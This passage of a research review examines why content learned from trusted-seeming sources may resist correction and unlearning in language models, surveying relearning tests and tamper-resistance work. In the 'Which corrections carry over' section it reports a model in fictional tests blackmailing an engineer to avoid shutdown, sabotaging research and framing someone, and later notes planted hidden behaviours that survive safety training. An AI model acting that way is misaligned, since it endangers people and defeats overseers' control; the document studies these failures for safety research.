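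In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found a much less persistent effect. They trained one copy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on about 2,500 invented documents that encouraged concern for animals, and a second copy on a similar number of questions and answers. On a test of moral reasoning about animals, the copy trained on documents scored 76.8% and the other scored 40.4%. After fine-tuning on 2,500 unrelated examples, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000 examples they were 52.2% and 51.7%, so the documents no longer gave an advantage.

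Brazilek and Tidmarsh think their results differ from those of Tice and colleagues because they trained a model on the documents after it had already been fine-tuned. This probably does not fully explain the difference, because in another of their experiments they started from a model that had not been fine-tuned, and ordinary fine-tuning still reduced its scores sharply. The amount of data may matter more, since Tice and colleagues used about five billion tokens of invented documents, roughly a thousand times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh.

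They also report that, while developing the documents, they found appeals to trusted institutions especially effective at increasing concern for animals. This could be because the model had learned to prioritise text that cites such institutions, treating the citations as a usefulness indicator. But they give no figures for how effective the appeals were, and they did not check whether documents containing them had longer-lasting effects.

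### Which corrections carry over

In the studies described so far, the later training was mostly not aimed at the earlier content. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes deliberate attempts to correct a fault. In tests using fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average, by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The researchers think this happened mainly because its safety training had covered conversations but not tasks in which it acted on its own, so it relied on what pretraining had taught it about AI in stories.

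They tried several kinds of corrective data:

| Corrective data | Tokens | Bad actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI acts well | 30 million | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | 30 million | 3 |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1 |
| Advice to people who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1 |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action in nearly the same situation had only a small effect. Adding the reasons for the action worked much better. In another dataset, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. This data still worked as well as the largest set, with a twenty-eighth of the tokens. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate of bad actions was 19%.

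The advice data also improved the model's conduct on a broader set of automated audits, more than training on situations close to the test did. So a narrow correction can make a fault harder to find, because it removes the fault from the test but leaves it in other situations.

For the WHO error, the nearest equivalent of a narrow correction is a set of pages that repeat "The WHO was founded in 1948". Training on them might correct the model's answer about the founding date but still leave it giving the wrong age for the organisation in 1958. Pages that use the date in different ways, such as accounts of the tenth anniversary or a timeline of the United Nations, should correct related answers better. *Believe It or Not* supports this for facts, as training on varied documents spread a planted belief to related questions better than training on paraphrases of one description.

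A model's earlier training also affects how well a correction generalises. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about the values the models were meant to have, then fine-tuned them identically. The models could end up with different values, depending on the documents. The same corrections may therefore work well on one model and poorly on another.

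Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about AI systems that behave well. In one experiment, this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was an easier test of persistence than training on an unrelated subject would have been.

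Safety training has clear limits in any case. Researchers have planted hidden harmful behaviours that survived it, and *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) has since reported further failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud.

### Corrections as documents or as chats

One result in *Teaching Claude Why* bears more directly on learned priorities. The researchers converted their documents about Claude's principles into chats, in which the assistant answered a user's question with a lightly reworded version of the document. Models trained on the original documents remembered the facts better and made up fewer than models trained on the chats. The advantage was smaller on open-ended questions about values.

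Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model learned so much true information from documents in pretraining that it became "accustomed to incorporating information in this format". If they are right, the document format is a usefulness indicator that the model has learned to prioritise. They did not test this explanation, and they also suggest that training on chats may teach the model that the assistant tends to make things up on the topic. Documents could also be easier to learn facts from, whatever the model had read before.

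The result concerns how well a model learns new information, so it is more relevant to corrections than to errors. It is consistent with the prediction that a model would learn less from corrections that lack the marks of the data it has learned to prioritise, and it suggests writing corrections as documents even when people will use the model in a chat. To test the explanation, a developer could start with copies of a model that have the same error at the same strength, train them on the same corrections as documents, as chats and in an invented format, and count the steps each copy needs before it answers "1948". The developer could then train the copies on unrelated text to see which correction lasts longest.

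## Unlearning the content and checking that it is gone

When the unwanted content has no correct version to train on, a developer can use unlearning. In each round of the basic method, the developer draws one batch from the forget set and one from the retain set, then takes an ordinary training step on the objective given earlier, −(loss on forget set) + α × (loss on retain set). The step raises the loss on the false WHO page and holds down the loss on sound text. Setting α to 0 gives plain gradient ascent.

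The first term has no natural stopping point. The loss on "1949" reaches about 14 when the model gives it a probability of one in a million, and the objective keeps improving as the probability falls further. The retrained baseline would have a lower loss. Its training data excludes the false page but includes plenty of other text about the WHO, so it would predict most of the page's words well and might give "1949" a probability of a few per cent. The developer therefore wants to raise the loss only to the baseline's level, but usually can't afford to train the baseline and so doesn't know where to stop.

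Other methods replace the first term. MaxEnt (maximising entropy) trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens when it reads text from the forget set. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the model's internal activations on such text in a random direction. Some developers train the model on wrong answers or on "I don't know". *K-Bench* (2026) points out that methods like these assume a model's answers to held-out questions are enough to show what it still knows. It also describes methods that leave the weights unchanged and alter inputs, activations or outputs while the model is in use. With these methods, the false date may stay in the weights even if no user sees it.

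### Why raising the loss misses the target

*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) tested gradient ascent on classifiers of small photographs. It compared how confidently 100 unlearned models and 100 retrained ones classified each picture. With or without a retain set, most runs either barely changed the original model or damaged it badly. A few runs seemed to forget ten random pictures, but only with the right learning rate and stopping point, which the researchers could identify only by using the retrained models.

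They blame the statistical dependence between the forget set and the retain set. Suppose the forget set is a random sample of n training pictures. The retrained model has never seen them, so it should classify them about as well as any other new pictures. The probability that its accuracy on the two groups differs by at least ε is at most

2 × exp(−2nε²)

For 1,000 pictures and a difference of five percentage points, that is about 1.3%. If the retrained model does well on new pictures, an unlearned model that fails on the forget set does not match it, even if it appears to have forgotten the content thoroughly.

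A toy example in the paper shows how the damage happens. Four positive examples lie at the same point, and the developer wants the model to forget two of them. A model retrained without those two still classifies the point correctly because it learns from the other two. In the combined objective, however, the two examples to be forgotten cancel the two to be kept, so the point has no effect on training. The resulting boundary misclassifies both retained examples, and later training on the retain set may not be able to move it back.

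The WHO page also has very close neighbours, since the false sentence and the true one differ only in the year. Applying the loss to the year alone may not solve the problem, since Deeb and Roger tried this in their experiments on language models and found no significant difference.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show that ascent fails to match retraining, but their experiments don't show that the content is hidden. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) offers one explanation of how content could stay hidden in a language model. Training can make "Paris" less likely in "The capital of France is Paris" by removing the fact, but also by damaging the model's representation of "capital" or its ability to predict that an answer follows "is". Unlearning this sentence also disrupted "The capital of Spain is Madrid"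 84% as strongly, judging by the similarity of the weight updates. Later training on other facts can repair the general knowledge these sentences share, which may make the hidden fact available again.

In 50 unlearning runs, Sondej and Yang measured how much the model had forgotten by the time its loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. They then fine-tuned each model on related facts. Forgetting from before that point lasted, but the fine-tuning reversed most of the later forgetting. This may explain the earlier results of Deeb and Roger, who let accuracy on the retain set drop by up to 5%.

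*When Forgotten Facts Return* describes a similar process in knowledge-graph embeddings, where all facts about an entity share one list of numbers. Unlearning one fact changes the list and damages the model's knowledge of some true facts about the same entity. Ordinary further training restores that knowledge by moving the numbers back, which also brings back the forgotten fact.

This complicates the earlier prediction that gradient ascent should work better on a marked error than on an equally strong unmarked one. If the model has learned to connect encyclopedia entries with much other text, gradient ascent on one entry may also damage more of what the model learned from that text, and a developer who stops at a fixed amount of damage would have to stop sooner. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens.

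### The relearning test

In their relearning test, which trains the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and tests it on others, Deeb and Roger report the result as a ratio:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after this training / accuracy of the original model after the same training

The earlier figure of at least 88% is this rate for facts from pretraining. The unlearning used plain sentences and the test used multiple-choice questions, so the facts had to return in a different format. Accuracy often returned even when the researchers dropped the retain set and ran the unlearning without limiting the damage to the model.

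The results were very different for randomly generated birthdays taught to the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35% after unlearning by gradient ascent with a retain set, or by training on wrong answers. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached an accuracy of at most 31.2% after the same training, so if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, the unlearned model did little better than guessing. The recovery rate was still high with RMU.

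Results from testing the claim about learned priorities on the saved models from the IML experiment might not apply to pretrained content. Those models learned their definitions by fine-tuning, so both the marked and the unmarked definitions might be easy to remove. Deeb and Roger tested only one fine-tuned dataset, so it is unclear how general the difference between fine-tuned and pretrained content is.

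Later work has found that additional training can restore forgotten content without containing any of it. *DurableUn* (2026) reports that, in a model unlearned with gradient ascent, 50 training steps on 200 unrelated examples raised accuracy on the forget set from 2.8% to 43.6%. With two other unlearning methods, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 11.3% and from 1.1% to 22.2%.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* examines which harmless data have this effect. The researchers made a model forget the full names of invented authors, then trained it on one of two datasets. One contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, worded almost the same as the forgotten questions. When the model had been made to forget with 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the questions about the same authors brought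 back none of the names, although the example answer in the paper contains the author's name. Training on the similarly worded questions brought names back after a few steps.

Earlier researchers concluded that the topic of the training data mattered most for recovery, but they trained for one pass through datasets of different sizes, so the larger datasets got more training steps. When later researchers gave every dataset the same number of steps and recorded the highest recovery during training, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. In one case, meaningless filler text restored about as much as descriptions of the forgotten subject.

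*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* suggests that gradient alignment between the new text and the forgotten answers could explain such recoveries. This explanation applies to content learned in fine-tuning, not in pretraining.

So a later batch of encyclopedia entries about other organisations might bring back the WHO error, "1949", because the entries contain sentences like "The organisation was founded in 1951". That could look like the effect of a learned priority, although similar wording would be enough to explain it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* also reports that paraphrasing the forget set in many different sentence forms before unlearning reduced relearning and made the forgetting faster.

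### Reading the result against a model that never had the content

*Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) uses classifiers of handwritten digits to show how much the comparison with a retrained model can matter. All the unlearned models in the table had zero accuracy on the forgotten class, as did a model retrained without it. The researchers then applied two checks. One refits the last layer of the network on all the classes, including the forgotten one. The other leaves the network unchanged and uses a linear map to translate its internal features into those of the original model.

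| Model | Accuracy after refitting the last layer (%) | Accuracy after translating the features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.5 | 97.1 |
| Retrained without the class | 95.3 | 58.6 |
| Fine-tuned on the other classes | 97.7 | 84.1 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 96.8 | 93.3 |

A score of 96.8% after refitting is weak evidence that the class was still in the network, because the retrained model scored 95.3% without ever having seen the class. It could do so because features learned from other digits are nearly sufficient to recognise it. Translating the features separates the models much better, and on that test the unlearned models are clearly closer to the original than to the retrained one.

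A retrained language model might also move towards the wrong date during a relearning test, for example if the extra text mentions a tenth anniversary in 1959. *When Forgotten Facts Return* deals with this by subtracting the retrained model's gain:

leakage = rise in the unlearned model − rise in the retrained model

Suppose the same extra training raises the share of "1949" answers from 2% to 40% in the unlearned model and from 5% to 12% in the retrained one. The leakage is 38 − 7 = 31 percentage points. A developer who looked only at the unlearned model would overestimate the failure, but only by 7 points here.

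The paper also proposes an unlearning method that predicts how later training will repair the shared numbers and chooses changes that should survive that repair. On two knowledge graphs, it leaked 46% to 82% less than the strongest existing method. Applying it to a language model would be much harder, because a fact in a knowledge graph depends on only three lists of numbers.

### Memories that return without new exposure

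A model can appear to forget a text and later recall it, even when no one has tried to make the model unlearn it. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, tracked texts that occurred only once in the training data of Pythia-1B and Amber-7B. At intervals during pretraining, they gave each model the first 32 tokens of a text and counted the edits needed to turn its continuation into the real next 64 tokens. They filtered out texts with long passages that also appeared elsewhere in the data.

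The models never memorised most of these texts. Their recall of the others fluctuated but did not decline overall. Some texts that Pythia could not reproduce after 10,000 training steps were recognisable after 19,000, without the model seeing them again. Adding random noise to the weights could also uncover hidden texts. Duan and colleagues conclude that the memory is stable and that further training mostly changes whether it shows in the output. They measured recitation, so it is unclear whether recall of an internalised fact would fluctuate in the same way.

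Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found a more regular pattern and identified its cause. They trained a small transformer on two sets of invented biographies with no answers in common, so a city in one set never appeared in the other. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from the second set. Recall of the first set collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and then slowly declined.

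At the start of fine-tuning, every new fact pushes the model towards the same group of answers. Because questions about old and new people have similar wording, this push also shifts the internal representations of the old facts, all in the same direction. The model now favours answers from the second set, but the differences between the old facts remain. The network rescales each representation to a fixed length, so a large common shift leaves less room for what is specific to each person. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, training therefore reverses the shift, and the old facts become readable again. The slow decline comes from changes specific to each fact, which do erase it.

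The old facts also recovered in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, when the new facts were about invented people with randomly chosen employers and cities. When the new facts were about real products, whose type gives a clue to the manufacturer, the old facts never recovered on their own. Most of them returned when the researchers removed a single direction from each weight update, but removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Palit and colleagues studied only one pretrained model, and the two kinds of new facts also differed in other ways.

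An unlearning method that trains a model to answer "I don't know" to thousands of questions might also create a common shift. If so, the false WHO date could disappear from the answers and later return during unrelated training, even if the model has no hidden preference for its source. Palit and colleagues did not test unlearning, but their results are a good reason to repeat the checks after later rounds of training.

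### Blocking updates that do harm

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, try to avoid damaging the rest of the model in the first place. Their method is called MUDMAN (meta-unlearning with disruption masking and normalisation), and each round has four parts:

1. Train the main model on a batch from the retain set, and keep a running average of these gradients.
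2. Train a separate copy of the model on a batch from the forget set, so that the copy becomes good at the unwanted content.
3. Use the copy to compute the gradient for unlearning, and rescale it to a fixed length.
4. Apply this gradient to the main model, but only to weights where it has the same sign as the retain gradient.

If g_u is the unlearning gradient for one weight and g_r is the retain gradient, the update uses

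g_u if sign(g_u) = sign(g_r), and 0 otherwise

A small enough update to the unmasked weights should therefore also improve performance on the retain set. This masking accounted for most of the method's advantage.

The copy addresses the problem of content that is stored but unused, which an ordinary gradient cannot reach. Sondej and colleagues hypothesise that training the copy on the forget set reactivates this content, so that the unlearning gradient can then reach it in the main model. If they are right, MUDMAN might suit selective retrieval, in which a model stores a falsehood but rarely uses it.

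The researchers tried to remove knowledge about dangerous biology and the ability to write Python code from three models with between 14 million and one billion weights. After unlearning, they fine-tuned each model on the forget set. They report a 40% improvement over TAR (tampering attack resistance), an earlier method they adapted for the comparison. In the biology experiment, they rejected any run that lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by more than one percentage point. They describe the extra computation and memory as minimal, though finding good settings took hundreds of trials per method.

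The tests used small models and tried to bring back the content only by fine-tuning. They did not include Deeb and Roger's version, which uses separate facts for training and testing. Sondej and Yang later found that masking individual weights still allows some damage, because the harmful part of an update affects whole rows and columns of a weight matrix. In their example with capital cities, masking rows and columns reduced the damage to another fact from 33% of the desired effect to 5%.

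Their newer method, CIR, goes further by removing features common to many texts before it computes the update. They tested it on a Llama model with eight billion weights, using separate facts for relearning and evaluation. After relearning, the drop in accuracy was over 30 times larger than with the best alternative, with a thirtieth of the damage to general performance. CIR took less than three seconds of GPU time per fact. A result from an ordinary unlearning run that seems to be the effect of a learned priority may therefore only be due to a poor unlearning method.

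### Copying the behaviour into damaged weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked whether a model that behaves perfectly after unlearning must have lost the unwanted content. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model on only the English text as the retrained baseline. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the baseline's outputs on text in both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable.

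When both were trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the baseline. A model that started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same baseline learned Korean about as slowly as the baseline did. The same happened with arithmetic, where the models were supposed to know addition and subtraction but not multiplication and division. So even an almost exact match in behaviour does not mean that the weights match.

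Training one model to imitate another is called *distillation*, and companies already use it to make cheaper models. Lee and colleagues suggest unlearning the content first, then distilling the unlearned model into a new one that doesn't inherit its weights. This made relearning much slower, though how much depended on how well the unlearning had worked. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8% on those to remove, compared with 80% and 1.3% for MaxEnt. Distillation was less effective after RMU.

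Distilling into an entirely new model is expensive, so the researchers also developed UNDO (unlearn, noise, distil on outputs). It starts from the unlearned weights and partly destroys them:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Here α has a different meaning from the α in the unlearning objective. At α = 0 the weights are unchanged, and at α = 1 nothing remains of the original weights. The damaged model then learns to imitate the unlearned one until it has recovered most of its useful abilities. More damage makes relearning slower, but the repair takes more computation. At its strongest setting, UNDO made the model about as resistant to relearning as a retrained one, using 60–80% of the computation that retraining needs. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas retraining requires the developer to find all the unwanted text.

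The results were weaker for Gemma-2-2B, an existing pretrained model from which the researchers tried to remove knowledge relevant to weapons. UNDO slowed relearning, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average, and other methods achieved similar trade-offs. Lee and colleagues think the distillation was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining. That is plausible, but a longer run would also need an amount of compute closer to that of retraining. Damage alone does not guarantee removal, and the amount needed probably varies with the model and the content, so a developer would still have to run a relearning test.

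Distillation could also weaken a learned priority, because the priority is a property of the old model's weights. But the new model trains on much the same kind of text and might learn the same priority again. There seems to be no evidence either way.

### Deliberate resistance to training

Some researchers have tried to make models *tamper-resistant*, so that later fine-tuning cannot restore dangerous abilities. RepNoise adds noise to the model's internal representations of harmful text. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) searches for weights where small changes have little effect on the output.

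Neither has held up well. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, models protected by RepNoise or SAM deteriorated significantly after 500 steps of relearning. Deeb and Roger tested a model supplied by RepNoise's developers and restored its accuracy to the level they got by fine-tuning the original model. They add that TAR's developers report a weakness to some kinds of fine-tuning.

If methods designed to resist training fail within several hundred steps, resistance that arises by accident should be even weaker. Ordinary pretraining doesn't reward a model for keeping a false date after someone tries to remove it. A learned priority is therefore unlikely to protect an error from a determined developer indefinitely.

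It is weaker against more modest versions of the claim. Tamper-resistance methods usually alter a finished model over a relatively short period, while a learned priority could develop over all of pretraining. Work on early exposure and training order suggests that this difference in timing can matter, even when two models look alike at the end of training.

These methods also protect a safeguard rather than a fact. When tamper resistance fails, the model usually recovers something it learned in pretraining. The failures are therefore evidence both that late changes are fragile and that pretrained content is durable. That durable content would include a false encyclopedia entry learned in pretraining.

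Finally, the claim is comparative. If an unmarked error takes 100 steps to remove and a marked one takes 300, the marked error is harder to remove, even though both are gone before step 500. The failure of tamper resistance is no reason to expect both errors to take the same number of steps.

### Persistence without a learned priority

Content survived unlearning in many of these experiments, even though none of them introduced a usefulness indicator. Learned priorities that nobody looked for may explain this in the pretrained models. They are a much less likely explanation for the small bilingual model, which relearned Korean quickly because it had already learned the language.

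So if the false WHO date returns after unlearning, that alone isn't evidence that appearing on an encyclopedia-like page made it harder to remove.

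## Telling a learned priority apart from other causes of persistence

A false date from an encyclopedia entry could be hard to remove because many other pages copied it. Repetition is the best-documented alternative to a learned priority as an explanation for persistence. Removal can also depend on how much other knowledge is connected to the content, and on when and for how long the model trained on it. Encyclopedias probably differ from forums in most of these ways, so a test of whether a learned priority makes content harder to remove has to hold them fixed.

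### Repetition

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 10,000 invented people. One group's biographies appeared ten times as often as the rest, in varied wording. By the end of training, the models scored about 80% on questions about both the frequent group and a comparison group.

The researchers then applied unlearning to the questions about one group at a time. In the smallest model, the score on questions about employers fell below 20% for both groups. But when the model had to complete a biography, its score stayed about 20 points higher for the frequent group. The gap persisted in larger models and with a second method. The exception was training the model to answer "I don't know", which left biography completion above 98% for both groups.

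They found a similar pattern in OLMo-7B, an open language model built by Ai2. They grouped real facts, such as countries and their capitals, by how often the two names appeared close together in the pretraining data. Typical counts were at least 100 times higher in the frequent group. For the same damage to the rest of the model, frequent facts were harder to remove. Even when the model stopped giving them as answers, it could still recognise them in true-or-false questions. This comparison isolates the effect of frequency less well than the one with invented people, because famous capitals differ from obscure ones in more than their counts. It also requires access to the training data, and Ai2's *Machine unlearning with Olmo* (2025) points out that such an analysis is effectively impossible for most language models.

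Frequency also affects what survives pretraining. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) tracked a tiny model, with 11.5 million weights, as it learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she". Trained on web text, the model followed this rule 94% of the time after 925 steps but almost never by step 3,500, although the data still contained examples of the rule. By then it favoured the more common word "he". When the training data was simple stories with many more examples of the rule, the rule survived in all nine runs.

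Li and Sreedhar then edited the stories before training, replacing "an" with "a" before vowels. With 23 correct examples for every wrong one, the model used "an" correctly 96% of the time. With roughly equal numbers it did so 67% of the time, and with no correct examples it never did. Restoring a rule was much harder. Adding examples of the "she" rule to the web text did not bring it back, even at three times the density that had sustained it in the stories.

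These edits changed the data from the start, so they don't simulate a correction that arrives after the error. They also concern grammar, and nobody has tried them on a larger model. But they show that content can last or disappear depending on how often the data supports it, without any priority for a source. A model also learns a priority from regularities in its data, so the priority might fade during training too. An experiment should therefore measure the priority just before introducing the false content.

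### Connections to other knowledge

An earlier study of image classifiers identified two other causes. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, measured how strongly a model memorises an example as

P(correct if the example is in the training data) − P(correct if it is left out)

where "correct" means matching the example's label. An ordinary picture of a cat scores near zero because other pictures of cats teach the same thing. A mislabelled picture scores high because the model can learn the wrong label only from that picture.

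The researchers removed sets of 3,000 pictures and compared the results with retrained models. Most methods matched the retrained model less closely when the pictures were highly memorised, but methods that train on new, random labels matched it more closely. All the methods did worse when the model's internal representations of the pictures to forget were mixed in with those of the pictures to keep.

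By this measure, a false WHO page that nobody copied should be hard to remove, whatever its format. If hundreds of pages copied the error, removing any one of those pages would be trivial, because the retrained baseline would still answer "1949". Krishnan and colleagues found frequent facts harder to remove because they tested whether the model could still produce the fact, not whether it matched a retrained model. Repetition can therefore make it easier to untrain one page but harder to remove the claim from the model.

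In language models, the effect of connections depends on the removal method. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, recorded which names appear together in the Harry Potter books and in Wikipedia articles about US senators. They then scored each question by how well connected its names were. Before unlearning, four models did better on questions with well-connected names, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. Training the models on generic replacement text weakened these correlations to between 0.16 and 0.33. Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs made them negative, between −0.14 and −0.25.

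Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share weights with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent damages those weights repeatedly. A learned priority could produce a similar reversal between methods, since marked content should resist unmarked corrections but gradient ascent should work well on it. If encyclopedia topics are also better connected than forum topics, a reversal would not show which cause produced it.

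A model can also work out a fact it no longer stores from related facts that it still does. For instance, a model that has lost the false founding date might reconstruct it from a false report of a tenth anniversary in 1959. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) reports that unlearning looks substantially less effective once the evaluation includes related facts that support the removed one. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes finding and cutting the paths from those related facts to the removed one.

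### When and how the model learned the content

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, compared the unlearning of pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge in two models that handle both images and text. The pretrained knowledge concerned real people and landmarks, and the researchers fine-tuned the models on invented ones. Under the same unlearning method, performance on the invented people and landmarks dropped sharply within the first pass through the forget set, while performance on the real ones declined much more slowly. The gap was smaller when averaged over eight methods, partly because some removed very little and others severely damaged the model.

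One reason is that fine-tuned content has a perfect remedy in principle, which is to return to the weights from before fine-tuning. No such earlier version exists for pretrained content. Under certain assumptions, Chew and colleagues prove that removing it must lower performance on other knowledge by at least

μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

γ is the required drop in the target knowledge, and K is the most that this knowledge can change per unit of movement in the weights, so the weights must move at least γ/K. The constant μ describes how quickly other knowledge deteriorates as the weights move, and ε₀ limits how much a small movement could improve it. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption behind μ is strong. They also used only LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, so full fine-tuning might behave differently.

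Longer training does not always make content harder to remove. In *grokking*, a network first fits its training data and only much later starts to do well on new data. In *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, Liang and Li (2025) applied the same unlearning methods to image classifiers before and after this change. In one comparison, unlearning lowered accuracy on the pictures to be forgotten from 86% to 85% in the early network and from 100% to 79% in the grokked one, which had trained for longer. The grokked network also did better on other pictures.

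A possible explanation is that the gradients for the pictures to forget and the pictures to keep pointed in almost the same direction in the early network, with a cosine similarity of 0.999. In the grokked network the similarity was 0.426, so a step to unlearn the first set disturbed the second less.

Liang and Li could not make their language model grok as a whole, so they compared examples it had learned well by the twentieth pass through the data with examples it learned later. The early ones were generally easier to remove. If a priority makes a model learn marked content sooner, this result suggests that the content would be easier to remove, not harder as claimed. But the examples were not randomly assigned to be learned early or late, so those learned early may have been easier in other ways.

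Difficulty also varies among facts that a model learned from the same dataset. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) traced a *circuit* for each example in a benchmark of invented author profiles, meaning the internal connections that contribute most to the answer. Examples that were easy to remove tended to use short paths through the early and middle layers, and hard ones used deeper paths near the output. The researchers then used the circuits to select new sets of examples to remove. The average unlearning score was 57.8 for the standard set, 43.7 for the hard set and 61.1 for the easy set.

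The reference circuits came from examples that had already proved hard or easy to remove, so the result doesn't show that deep circuits cause resistance. A difference in circuits also wouldn't rule out a learned priority, since the priority might lead a model to store marked content in deeper circuits, though repetition might too.

### Why natural data cannot separate these causes

Other websites copy encyclopedia pages, journalists and quiz writers rely on them, and editors revise them to agree with other references. A claim on an encyclopedia page is therefore likely to appear many times in training data, in consistent form and with links to much else that the model has learned, while a claim in an anonymous forum post may appear once. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how much more often training data repeats trusted sources.

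Some of the overlap is built into usefulness indicators, because a document helps to predict others largely when they repeat or build on it. The data that could teach a model to prioritise encyclopedia pages would therefore also repeat much of their content.

Suppose a developer collects 100 errors from encyclopedia pages and 100 from forum posts, and the encyclopedia errors prove harder to remove. Any of the causes above could explain the difference. With a model like OLMo, the developer could choose errors that appear equally often in the training data. This would help a lot, but the errors could still differ in their connections or in when the model saw them. The frequencies would also be inexact if the developer counted passages where two names appear together, because some of those passages mention both names without making the claim.

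### A direct test

The two-tag experiment avoids these problems because the researchers assign the tags at random. Extending it to removal would take six steps:

1. **Create the priority.** Train a model on definitions with reliable and unreliable tags, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues did. Train a comparison model on data in which each tag is right half the time, so that the tags carry no information.
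2. **Teach false claims.** Give both models definitions of new aliases under the reliable, unreliable or never-seen tag. Use the same wording and number of repetitions for each tag, and choose new random strings for every run. These claims are "false" in the sense that the later corrections will contradict them.
3. **Measure the starting point.** Record how often each model gives the false answer, the probability it assigns to that answer, and whether it can recite the definition.
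4. **Apply the removal.** Make copies of each model. Train some on corrections under each of the three tags, apply at least two unlearning methods to others, and train one on unrelated text to measure ordinary forgetting.
5. **Run relearning tests.** Train each copy briefly on half of the removed claims and test it on the other half. In separate copies, reintroduce the same claims under each tag and count the steps until they return.
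6. **Include a never-exposed control.** Take a model with the same learned priority that never saw the false claims, and put it through the same removal and relearning.

The comparison model matters because one random string may be easier to learn from than another. If the tags affect removal even when they carry no information, the cause is not a learned priority. The never-exposed control shows how quickly a model with the priority learns the claims for the first time.

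Each group of claims should be removed from a separate copy of the model, since removing one group could disturb others with similar wording. The sentence patterns should be the same for every tag, because *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that similar wording can bring back forgotten names. Removal should also be tested at different strengths, because when Chew and colleagues raised the learning rate fivefold, the better of two unlearning methods became the worse one.

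Three tags on the false claims and three on the corrections already give nine combinations, and a few will probably show a difference by chance. Researchers should therefore write down their predictions in advance, as Li and Sreedhar did. Of their 42 predictions, 22 succeeded, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored. Claims within one run share a model, so researchers should count each run as one observation. The original runs took little enough compute that repeating them many times with the extra stages is realistic.

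### How a stronger start can look like resistance

The easiest mistake is to compare the number of removal steps without considering where each group started. In this invented example, the model gives the false answer for 60% of the reliable-tag claims and 40% of the unreliable-tag claims. Each removal step lowers both figures by two percentage points until they reach 20%, the rate at which a model never exposed to the claims gives the false answer by guessing. The reliable-tag claims therefore take 20 steps and the unreliable-tag claims take 10, even though both fall at the same rate.

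| Removal steps | False answers, reliable tag (%) | False answers, unreliable tag (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 10 | 40 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |

The reliable-tag claims took 20 steps to reach the floor and the unreliable-tag claims took 10, because the reliable-tag claims started higher and both groups fell at the same rate. Once the reliable-tag claims were down to 40%, where the unreliable-tag claims had started, they needed another 10 steps, the same number as the unreliable-tag claims. If they had fallen by only one point per step from 40%, they would have needed another 20 steps, and the tag would have added resistance beyond the stronger start.

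Dividing each result by its starting value does not correct for different starting levels. After 10 steps, both sets of claims have lost 20 points, but the reliable-tag claims are at 67% of their starting level and the unreliable-tag claims are at 50%. Chew and colleagues plot their results relative to starting performance, so different starting levels could explain some of the gap they find between pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge, though probably not such a sharp early drop.

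One way to make the comparison fairer is to match exposure by repeating the claims equally often under every tag. This shows whether the tag makes a given document's content harder to remove, but how strongly the model has learned the claims before removal begins can still vary between tags.

*Matching starting accuracy* means repeating the unreliable-tag claims more often until the model gives both kinds of false answer equally often. Repetition can itself make claims harder to remove, so the unreliable-tag claims could become as resistant as the reliable-tag ones, hiding a real effect of the reliable tag. The model may also have learned one group of claims more strongly even when accuracy is equal. The GPT-2 models of Krishnan and colleagues scored about the same on both groups of people before removal, yet kept more about the frequent group afterwards. It would be better to match the probability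 of the false answer as well.

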